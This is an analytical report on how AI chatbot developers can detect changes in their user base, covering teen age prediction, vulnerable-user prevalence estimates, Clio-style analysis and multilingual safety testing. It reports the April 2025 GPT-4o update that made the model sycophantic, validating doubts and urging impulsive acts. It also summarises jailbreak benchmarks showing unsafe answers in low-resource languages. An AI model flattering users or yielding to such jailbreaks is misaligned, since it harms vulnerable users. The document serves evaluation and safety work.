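The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested the system for its risk assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*. The test included several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages from these accounts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

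That result is hard to reconcile with a 12% miss rate. If the system had an independent 88% chance of catching each minor's account within a week, even three accounts would all escape detection only about twice in a thousand tries. A handful of accounts is too few to show why the results differ. The system may need more than a week of history, which would fit OpenAI's emphasis on patterns over time. The testers, who were imitating teenagers, may have missed signals that real ones give off. Or the miss rate may be much higher for minors who register as adults.

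Slow detection would leave teenagers without protections in the meantime. Fowler (2026), who worked on the assessment, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that a week is a long time for a child to go without them, and that OpenAI should either identify teenagers faster or check ages before giving access. Slow detection would also cause the developer to undercount teenagers during rapid growth. If a million joined in September and the software took a month to recognise them, the developer would count almost none of them until October.

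### How other companies detect minors

Anthropic limits its Claude assistant to adults. In December 2025 it described classifiers that flag users who say in conversation that they are under 18. It disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. Google, by contrast, allows even children under 13 to use Gemini if a parent supervises the account. In 2025 it began estimating the ages of American account holders from signals such as their searches and the YouTube videos they watch, a much longer record than most chatbot companies have.

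In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend access to its AI characters for users who gave a teenager's date of birth and for users its age-prediction software flagged as likely teenagers. Character.AI, where people talk to characters that other users have created, has announced its own age estimation. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) note in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* that the company decided to end open-ended chats with characters for users under 18 from 25 November 2025.

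None of these announcements included error rates, so nobody outside the companies can rank their systems by accuracy. A teenager who is detected loses some content and features at OpenAI, the product's main function at Character.AI, and the whole account at Anthropic. Harsher consequences give teenagers more reason to hide their age, so a count based on detection is likely to be least reliable where the rules are strictest. A teenager whose account is closed can also be counted twice if they return under a new email address.

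### Surveys of young people

Surveys can count teenagers who lied to the developer about their age, because they have less reason to lie to a researcher who can't restrict their account. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 survey, 67% of American 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT. Repeated surveys can also show how fast use is changing. Blake and colleagues cite British figures showing that the share of 13- to 18-year-olds who had used generative AI rose from 37% in 2023 to 77% in 2024. A developer with a safety case from 2023 therefore had good reason to recheck its assumption about minors a year later, whatever its own sign-up data showed.

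These figures describe the share of young people who use chatbots, whereas the safety case requires the share of users who are young. Converting one to the other requires the number of people under 18 where the assistant operates and its total number of users. Suppose the invented assistant operates in countries with 20 million people under 18, and 6% of them report in a survey that they used it in the past week. That makes 1.2 million minors, or 12% of its 10 million weekly users. The developer has to ask about the past week because someone who tried the assistant once in 2025 would count as having used it but may never return.

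Surveys are slow and expensive, and a small product may not appear in them. If only 0.1% of teenagers use an assistant, a survey of 2,000 teenagers would include about two users. Surveys cover younger children especially poorly, since many start at 13 and those that include nine-year-olds may have a parent in the room.

### Character.AI's Discord community

Some of the best outside evidence about a chatbot's young users came from self-introductions in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat platform. The community has more than 500,000 members. Blake and colleagues, at the University of Sydney, observed it for eight months from July 2024. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they collected posts from four of its channels, including 4,172 self-introductions in which members often gave their age, gender and country. They sorted the ages into bands.

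| Age given in the introduction | Number | Share of all introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 22 | 0.5% |
| 13 to 17 | 2,088 | 50.0% |
| 18 or over | 700 | 16.8% |
| None | 1,362 | 32.6% |

The paper's headline figure, that 50% were aged 13 to 17, is a share of everyone who posted an introduction, including those who gave no age. The counts don't support one passage that describes it as a share of those who disclosed their age. Of the 2,810 people who did give an age, 2,110 (75%) were under 18. Depending on how many of the other 1,362 were minors, the share of minors in the whole sample was between 51% and 83%, assuming that those who gave an age told the truth.

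These percentages can't be applied to Character.AI as a whole, which had more than 20 million monthly users. The people in the sample had joined a fan community and chosen to introduce themselves there, which teenagers may enjoy more than adults do. Blake and colleagues describe them as the platform's most engaged users. A third of them lived in the United States. Children had good reason to hide that they were under 13, since the rules barred them, so the 22 who admitted it are probably an undercount even within the sample.

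But a developer can have reason to question an assumption about its users without a precise estimate. Suppose its safety case stated that minors were 2% of users, but on its own public forum, 2,110 people said they were under 18 and 700 said they were adults. Those counts wouldn't establish the true share, but they would be a strong reason to measure it. The researchers needed only time and ethics approval, not access to company data, so the company could have done the same count sooner and more cheaply.

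Other public sources are less useful for estimating users' ages. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5.8 million Character.AI characters and analysed 2,468 of them, along with 2,078 Reddit posts. They learned a lot about what people wanted from the characters, much of it romantic role-play. But a character's description doesn't include its creator's age, and guessing a user's age from an interest in romance would misclassify many adults.

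### Correcting a classifier's count

Age prediction is the only one of these methods that covers every account every week, so the developer will probably rely on it for monitoring. It needs to correct the raw count first. Two properties of the classifier matter: its sensitivity, *Se*, which is the share of minors it flags, and its specificity, *Sp*, which is the share of adults it correctly leaves unflagged. If *p* is the true share of minors, the flagged share *f* consists of minors whom the classifier catches and adults whom it flags by mistake:

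*f* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *p* gives the correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose the invented assistant has a classifier with a sensitivity of 88%, which matches the 12% miss rate the Journal reported for ChatGPT, and a specificity of 95%. At launch it flags 6.7% of users. Corrected for the classifier's errors, the share of users under 18 is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.88 + 0.95 − 1), or about 2%. Some months later it flags 15.0%, and the corrected share is about 12%.

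| | At launch | Some months later |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share of users | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| True share under 18 | 2% | 12% |
| Minors flagged | 176,000 | 1,056,000 |
| Minors missed | 24,000 | 144,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 490,000 | 440,000 |

The raw figures overstate the number of minors at launch. There are 49 adults for every minor, so even though only 5% of adults are wrongly flagged, they make up nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts. The raw figures also understate the later change, because the flagged share slightly more than doubles while the true share of minors rises sixfold.

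The developer also needs to convert the 5% limit in its record of assumptions into a share of users flagged. When minors make up 5% of users, this classifier flags about 9.2% of all users. If the developer had compared the flagged share directly with the 5% limit, it would have declared the assumption false on launch day, when minors made up 2% of users.

It makes sense to leave declared minors out of this calculation. Few adults pretend to be minors, so the developer can count declared minors directly and apply the formula only to accounts that claim to be adults, using error rates for that group. This avoids the ambiguity in the 12% figure for ChatGPT, where including people who are easy to classify may have made the result look better.

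### When the error rates are wrong

The estimate is only as accurate as the error rates used in the formula, and when the share of minors is low, it is extremely sensitive to specificity. With 6.7% of users flagged, a specificity of 94% instead of 95% would bring the estimate below 1%, and 96% would push it above 3%. At 93% the estimate is negative, which means at least one of the inputs is wrong. Errors in specificity matter less when the share of minors is larger. With 15.0% flagged, the same one-point errors move the estimate only between about 11% and 13%.

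To estimate specificity to within a percentage point, the developer would need to run the classifier on about 1,800 randomly chosen adults of known age. Appeals can't replace this sample, because many wrongly flagged adults won't bother to appeal, so successful appeals give only a minimum count of these errors. Minors the classifier misses have no reason to complain, so the developer would learn almost nothing about them from appeals. To measure sensitivity, it would have to recruit teenagers through parents or schools, including some who had registered as adults.

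Even accurately measured error rates go out of date. Suppose many adults start using the assistant to help their children with homework, and specificity falls from 95% to 90%. The true share of minors is still 2%, but the classifier now flags 11.6% of users. With the old error rates, the formula gives 7.9%, well over the developer's limit, so the developer starts responding to a rise in minors that hasn't happened.

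The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose minors have reached 12% of users, but they have learned from videos and friends to avoid talking about school, and the classifier's sensitivity has dropped from 88% to 30%. The classifier flags 8.0% of users, and the formula gives 3.6%. The indicator is well within its limit even though the number of minors is six times what it was at launch.

A population shift can cause this kind of drift even when no one is trying to hide their age. Developers train classifiers on their existing users, but teenagers in a new country keep different school hours, take different exams and watch different programmes. Age also matters. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* found that the chatbots recognised five-year-olds far more easily than eleven-year-olds. If the new users are mostly seventeen, a sensitivity measured on thirteen-year-olds will overstate how many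 of them the classifier detects. The error rates are therefore least reliable when the mix of users is changing, which is when the developer needs them.

The developer's decisions can also change the classifier's error rates. Choosing the safer version when a user's age is in doubt catches more minors but wrongly flags more adults. That may be the right tradeoff for protecting teenagers, but if the developer changes how much doubt it tolerates, the share of users flagged will jump even though no new teenagers have joined. The developer needs to measure the error rates again after every such change, or keep a separate, fixed version of the classifier just for counting.

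The best remaining defence against an unnoticed drop in the classifier's sensitivity is to repeat the known-age sample regularly, perhaps every three months, and compare the corrected estimate with evidence that has different weaknesses. A teenager who fools the classifier may still answer a survey honestly. Heavy use that collapses every school holiday is hard to explain if only 2% of users are minors. If the classifier gives 3.6% and a survey gives 12%, the developer should assume the classifier's sensitivity has fallen until it has checked, rather than average the two figures.

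### The privacy objection

Age prediction requires a company to examine every user's behaviour to find the minority who are under 18. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and some may hold back if they know that the topics they raise are used to judge who they are. Correcting a mistake is also intrusive. TechRadar reports that adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen version objected to giving up privacy to get out of it. To correct the company's error, they had to provide a photograph of their face or their passport.

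OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when its principles conflict. It also points to limits on what it collects, such as Persona's seven-day deletion policy. Users who dislike having their age predicted can verify it instead, if that option is available to them, and OpenAI will then stop predicting it. Either way, they disclose personal information. The limits also depend on Persona, an outside company, deleting data as promised, which users can't check.

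Age tokens would address more of the objection because the proof of age would stay on the user's device. They would not work for someone without a suitable device or document, and a developer would still want a way to detect children using their parents' phones.

Monitoring the share of minors conflicts with privacy much less than protecting individual minors does, because a developer can check whether minors have passed 5% of users without deciding which accounts are theirs. It can run anonymous surveys, invite a few thousand users to join a paid study, or store only the weekly total of flagged accounts and discard the individual predictions. Getting that total still requires processing everyone's data, which some people will reasonably dislike. A developer that rejects age prediction on privacy grounds can still use surveys or a paid study to find out whether its assumption about minors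 holds.

Privacy promises can also make the count less accurate. OpenAI stops running age prediction on accounts after their owners verify their age, but those are the best accounts for measuring the classifier's errors. A developer that makes the same promise will have to recruit volunteers for its known-age sample, and these volunteers may not be typical of users who want to hide their age.

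## Detecting vulnerable users and new personal uses

Whether a user is suicidal is harder to verify than their age, because no document shows it. Accounts have no field for it, and few people would fill one in. Distress also comes and goes, so someone who was well at sign-up may be in crisis months later, or the reverse. The number of people in distress could therefore double even if the hypothetical assistant kept the same 10 million users.

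Signs that a user is vulnerable appear mainly in what they write. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and attributed this to her job search. If they couldn't tell how serious her condition was, a developer could hardly have inferred it from her age, country or hours online.

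### The groups developers track

Developers mostly look for psychiatric emergencies. Suicidal thinking ranges from a passing wish not to be alive to a definite plan. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, such as hearing voices or being convinced that strangers are inserting thoughts into one's head. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep and reckless decisions. OpenAI also tracks emotional reliance, although it is not an illness. The term means an exclusive attachment to the assistant that damages a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

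Eating disorders are a more recent addition to the list, at least for teenagers. According to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI says it will notify parents with linked accounts about conversations involving disordered eating as well as self-harm. This requires some way of detecting those conversations, but OpenAI has not included eating disorders in its estimates of how many users are in distress.

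Developers rarely track older people or people with cognitive impairment, such as dementia or a learning disability. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) names older adults, alongside children and people with mental health problems, as groups for whom a chatbot's faults may matter most. Age is a poor proxy for impairment, since most people over 70 have none. Someone with early dementia might ask about the same bank letter on four different days. Each conversation would look ordinary, so a detector that reads one conversation at a time would miss the repetition.

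### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
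| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* describes the suicide figure, 1.2 million, as users who talk about suicidal ideation, but OpenAI counted only those who gave explicit signs of planning or intent. The number who mention suicidal thoughts is probably larger.

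To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and used an automated system to flag conversations in real traffic. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's responses in serious situations, and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. That is only fair agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. OpenAI gave no figure for how often clinicians agree that a user is in danger, which anyone relying on the 0.15% estimate would need to know.

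A weekly share is a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would equal the weekly share of 0.15%. If different people did so each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. The actual figure is somewhere between the two. A rise in the weekly share could mean that more people are having crises or that each crisis lasts longer.

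OpenAI has not turned these estimates into a time series. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports 900 million weekly users and describes new tests based on simulated long conversations, but it gives no new prevalence figures. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teen use in October 2026, but a report on teens can't extend a series about users of all ages. OpenAI also warned from the start that later measurements might not be comparable, because its definitions and tools would change.

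### Analysing conversations without reading them

Anthropic's figures come from Clio, a tool that analyses conversations without showing them to staff. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as its topic, leaving out private details. The software then groups conversations with similar topics, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Groups with too few accounts or conversations are discarded. Finally, another model removes any summaries that still contain private information, and analysts see the rest.

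In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so even a small developer could afford one every week.

This kind of analysis can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. A classifier built to detect suicidal users finds only that group, whereas Clio derives its groups from the conversations themselves. Its interface can also highlight the fastest-growing ones. If thousands of people began asking the invented assistant to interpret their medical scans, Clio could show a new group before anyone had written an assumption about that use.

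The privacy protections make small groups harder to see, however. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. At that minimum, Clio would discard a pattern found in one conversation in 10,000 if the sample were 100,000 conversations, because the pattern would appear only about 10 times. The developer would need about 500,000 conversations, at a cost of about $244, and the software would still have to put all 50 matching conversations in the same group. The protections also don't guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final output, but they acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to written summaries, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from those summaries.

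*How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) used Clio to analyse about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. It classified 2.9% as "affective", meaning that the user sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. The study left out delusions and did not follow users over time, so it can't show how many users were psychotic or becoming dependent.

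To check the classifier, three people labelled 100 conversations in total. Claude agreed with them on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time, according to the study's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). If those 100 were typical of all traffic, only about three would have been affective, far too few to measure the classifier's errors in that category.

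A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) put the share of people seeking personal guidance at about 6%. The new category covered anyone asking what to do in their own life, including questions about careers, money and the law, and the researchers kept only one conversation per user. The figure therefore does not show that emotional use had doubled.

### The closest thing to a trend

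In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an imminent threat to someone's safety. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the vulnerability in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated severe would meet that standard, so the one in 300 is a rough figure. It is also a share of conversations, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's figures, which are shares of users.

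Sharma and colleagues then ran the same classifier on more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Vulnerability rose substantially over the year. A change in the classifier can't explain the rise, because they used the same one for every month. But Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

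The researchers could not establish why vulnerability rose. People might have been worse off, which the researchers thought unlikely, or more willing to confide in Claude. The mix of people who leave ratings might also have changed. For instance, as models improve, fewer users complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback.

A developer could use its account data to narrow down why signs of distress are rising. If they rise just as fast among people who joined two years ago as among everyone else, new arrivals are not the main cause. To distinguish worsening mental health from greater openness, the developer could invite a random sample of users to fill in a standard mental health questionnaire every few months. If their scores stay level while signs of distress in conversations increase, people are probably disclosing more.

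### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. The model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how testing missed the problem.

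OpenAI had run automated tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, although some covered questions about suicide and health. In a small trial, real users seemed to like the new model. Some staff who tried it by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the trial. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

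OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to the model, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined to cause the flattery. But the company also said that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which was "something we didn’t see as much even a year ago" and had not been a primary focus. Flattery can do far more damage to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone asking about a spreadsheet, so the change in use had made an existing fault more dangerous.

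OpenAI had already studied emotional use of ChatGPT with the MIT Media Lab and had research under way on emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company hadn't run the right tests. An entry in a record of assumptions could have connected the research to the release process. It might have stated that personal advice was a small share of use and required tests for sycophancy once that share passed a set limit.

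The trial also relied on the wrong measure. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Sharma and colleagues later found the same weakness in ratings of Claude, where conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. A developer could see satisfaction scores rise while its most vulnerable users come to harm.

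OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges to review millions of conversations for problems that affect users, including some users don't appear to notice. That approach might have caught the April fault after launch, since it doesn't depend on anyone complaining.

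### Why rare groups are hard to count

Suppose the invented assistant has a classifier for signs of suicidal planning, and that 0.15% of its 10 million weekly users, or 15,000 people, show them. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. It correctly flags 13,500 people and wrongly flags 99,850, so only about 12% of the people it flags actually show these signs.

If the group doubles, the flagged share of users rises only from 1.13% to 1.27%, because most flags are false alarms. A tiny drop in specificity would produce almost the same rise.

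| | At launch | Group doubles | Specificity falls to 98.87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected users | 15,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 13,500 | 27,000 | 13,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99,850 | 99,700 | 112,800 |
| Flagged share of all users | 1.13% | 1.27% | 1.26% |
| Share of flagged users who are affected | 12% | 21% | 11% |

The correction formula used for age prediction doesn't solve this. If specificity has fallen to 98.87% and the developer still enters 99%, the formula gives 0.30%, falsely indicating that the rate has doubled. To measure specificity to within 0.13 percentage points, the developer would need labels for about 22,500 unaffected users.

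A classifier's specificity per user can fall simply because people send more messages. Suppose the classifier checks each message, wrongly flags one in 10,000, and makes its errors independently. Someone who sends 100 messages a week has about a 1% chance of a false alarm that week. If people start sending 13% more messages, false alarms also rise by about 13%, which is enough to look like a doubling of the group the classifier is meant to detect. The new ChatGPT users whom OpenAI followed for six months increased their messages by far more than 13%.

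Some false alarms come from people who write about distress without being in distress themselves. Anthropic found that the counselling conversations on Claude included mental health professionals drafting clinical documents. If the invented assistant became popular with therapists, the number of users flagged as suicidal could rise even if no more people were at risk.

By the same arithmetic, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of users could not produce a raw share as low as OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%. OpenAI must either have wrongly flagged fewer than one user in 1,400 or have corrected its figures, but it didn't specify which in its announcement. It does acknowledge the problem of false positives, which it compares to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

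False alarms also use up reviewers' time. At five minutes each, 113,350 flagged users would keep about 236 people busy full time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it must review. At a stricter setting, with a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 60%, the hypothetical classifier would flag only about 19,000 people, nearly half of them truly affected, but it would miss 6,000 people in danger instead of 1,500.

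The strict setting is better for spotting a trend, because a doubling of the group raises the number of flagged users by 47%, compared with 12% under the lenient setting. It is worse for protecting people, so the developer can run both, using the lenient setting to decide who gets help and the strict one to monitor whether the group is growing.

### Telling a real rise from a measurement error

The most useful check is to have trained people label a random sample of the users whom the classifier flags. At launch, they would find about 119 truly affected users in every 1,000 flagged. That number would rise to about 213 if the affected group doubled, but fall to about 107 if the classifier's specificity slipped instead. The classifier would flag almost the same share of users in both cases, but a few weeks of labelling would tell them apart.

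Finding the people the classifier misses is harder. At launch, about one unflagged user in 6,600 is affected, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The developer can concentrate on users who scored just below the threshold, where most missed cases are likely to be, and take a smaller sample from the rest.

Raters make mistakes too. Anthropic's three raters labelled 11 conversations and settled their disagreements before starting on the main sample. A developer that labels every month should include some old conversations in each new batch, to check that its raters haven't become stricter or more lenient. Consent is another difficulty, because Anthropic let human reviewers read only conversations that users had chosen to share, and those users may not be typical. Inviting a random sample of users to take part would be better, though the most distressed may be the least likely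 to agree.

As with age prediction, the developer also needs a fixed version of the classifier for counting. When it has to replace that version, it can run the old and new ones on the same conversations for a month or two and measure how much their counts differ. Otherwise, nobody will know how much of the next change in the counts came from the new classifier. Even with a fixed classifier, the counts can drift as people adopt new slang, or as an updated assistant asks more about users' feelings and they reveal more that the classifier flags.

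A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps a developer decide when a change is large enough to matter. The developer plots each new figure against a centre line, which is the average from a baseline period, and two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below it. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a figure outside the limits. For monthly samples of 1,000 flagged users, the centre line would be 12% and the limits about 9% and 15%. A doubling of the group would raise the figure to 21%, well above the upper limit, but the slip in specificity would only lower it to 11%. A 25% rise in the group would raise the figure to 14.5%, so a single month's sample would probably miss it. Many charts therefore add a rule for smaller changes, such as investigating whenever eight figures in a row are above the centre line.

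The developer should chart the flagged share of all users separately, with limits based on its past week-to-week variation. With 10 million users, random sampling error is so small that limits based on it alone would trigger an alarm at every school holiday. The centre line should stay where it was when the developer wrote the safety case. If the developer recalculates it every quarter, a slowly growing group could double within two years without crossing a limit.

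## Detecting and testing for new countries and languages

A developer that has checked its classifiers only in English can't rely on them to count teenagers or people in distress who write in Hindi or Portuguese. Its safeguards may also be untested in those languages. When people in a new country start using an assistant, the developer has to notice, and then find out how much of its original assessment holds for them.

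### How an assistant reaches a new country

A developer has time to run tests before an announced launch, but people in a new country can also start using the model without one. A popular video might bring the hypothetical assistant half a million Brazilian users in a month. Another company may also build the model into its own product, such as a bank's help chat in Kenya, and the developer may know who that company is but not who uses the product.

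Payment details show where subscribers live, but most new users don't subscribe. Indians downloaded the ChatGPT app more than 29 million times in the 90 days before August 2025 but spent only about $3.6 million in the app, or 12 cents per download, according to Appfigures data in Outlook Respawn. A developer can still collect a billing country from users on a free plan. OpenAI later gave Indians a free year of a paid plan, and 91mobiles' *ChatGPT Go subscription available for free for 12 months in India* explains that it took a temporary charge of one or two rupees to verify a payment method. Such a check identifies the country of the payment account, which may belong to the user's parent.

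Network location covers users who pay nothing. It is wrong for anyone using a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, and for staff whose employer routes its traffic through another country. The language of the prompts shows which tests the developer needs, but not where the user is. Portuguese could come from Brazil, Portugal or Angola, and many Indians write in English, or in Hindi with Latin letters, which software may not recognise as Hindi. The hypothetical developer's record of assumptions tracks only untested languages, so it would miss half a million new users in Nigeria who write in English and need a Nigerian helpline. The record needs a second row for countries.

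These signals mostly disappear when another company runs the product. The developer sees only the address of that company's server, so it has to ask the company for reports on users' countries, languages and ages. The company may not have this information, or may prefer not to share it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, get no signal. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) notes that small open-weight models are increasingly used in products for African and diaspora users. Public sources can fill some of the gap. Google (2026) describes checking its logs for new patterns of adoption and monitoring social media and trusted partners.

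A partner's product may also be less safe than the developer's own. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model behaved appropriately in 94% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm in Anthropic's own app, but in 60% through the bare interface that other companies use, without the app's standing instructions. The margins of error are wide, at 7 and 14 points respectively. Still, a partner that launches in a new country with minimal instructions of its own may start from the lower figure.

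### What may not carry over

Helpline numbers are an obvious example. Researchers in Poland posed as a suicidal user to 29 chatbots. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country, Scienceline reported. Most of the numbers were American, and even after learning the user's location, only just over half of the chatbots gave the right one, according to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*. In products where nobody expects a crisis, the numbers may not work in any country. Futurism found in November 2025 that Amazon's shopping assistant frequently gave incorrect helpline numbers, some with the wrong number of digits.

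Safety classifiers may also work less well in new languages, and developers don't always check. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight content classifier in 14 languages, but the test used general-knowledge exam questions, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not directly assess how well the software classifies content. There is little research on classifying crisis messages, even in widely spoken languages. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) presents what is apparently the first suicide-risk classifier for helpline calls in Levantine Arabic, and its performance varied substantially with the underlying model and the definition of risk.

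Slang is a problem even when a classifier handles the standard language well. Some Korean slang replaces characters with others that look similar, so "meongmeongi" (doggy) becomes "daengdaengi". Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this in *ROK-FORTRESS*, a Korean and English safety test. A filter could miss a drug name disguised in the same way, and a translated list of English slang would not include it.

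Hazards and laws also vary by place. Lee and colleagues count evading compulsory military service among the crimes specific to Korea. A developer that lists hazards with Americans in mind would probably leave it out. India's data protection act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child, whereas the American children's privacy law covers only those under 13, so an age band that satisfies one law can be wrong for the other.

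### How far the gap in refusals has closed

Most research on safety across languages tests whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English will answer it in another language, such as Swahili. In 2023, a benchmark called MultiJail put the same harmful prompts to models in ten languages and drew out unsafe answers much more easily in languages with little training data.

Lee and colleagues repeated MultiJail on 13 models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, and collected 81,900 responses. Models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2% of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. The overall gap was 2.3 percentage points, but models differed widely.

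| Model | Extra unsafe answers in the three low-resource languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8 billion parameters) | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | +17.4 |

So for this kind of test, the old finding no longer holds for the best models, but it still holds for many small or open ones. (The paper's text puts every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model within one point, which doesn't match its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro.) The benchmark is also old and public, so developers may have trained their models to pass it. It uses one language at a time, whereas many people mix two in a single message. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists mixed-language prompts among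 those that can weaken safety training.

The largest government test covered two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and other members of an international network of AI safety institutes gave the models up to 699 prompts per language in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. All languages came within about 10–15% of English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to these prompts were acceptable. English was not always the safest language, and its privacy results were 8 and 14 points below those of the best other language.

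The five harm categories in that exercise did not include self-harm. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the network's next exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later joint exercise.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal states still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages, but this was less likely to produce a refusal. Refusals can therefore fail in a language even when the model understands it well enough to recognize a harmful request, so a developer can't infer from good exam results in Bengali that its model's refusals work in Bengali.

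Tests become less reliable for very small languages. *SomaliBench Eval* compared refusals in English and Somali across four open-weight models. Most of the Somali output from three of them was incoherent, off-topic or in another language, so nobody could score it as a refusal or as help. A low refusal rate in Somali may therefore reflect unusable replies rather than dangerous instructions, although an incoherent reply is still no use to someone in a crisis.

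In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 14 models 1,235 adversarial tasks and found that the average risk score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. When they removed the jailbreak tactics and kept only the plain requests, the gap shrank for closed models, and open models scored as riskier in Korean than in English. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from jailbreak tactics that worked better in English.

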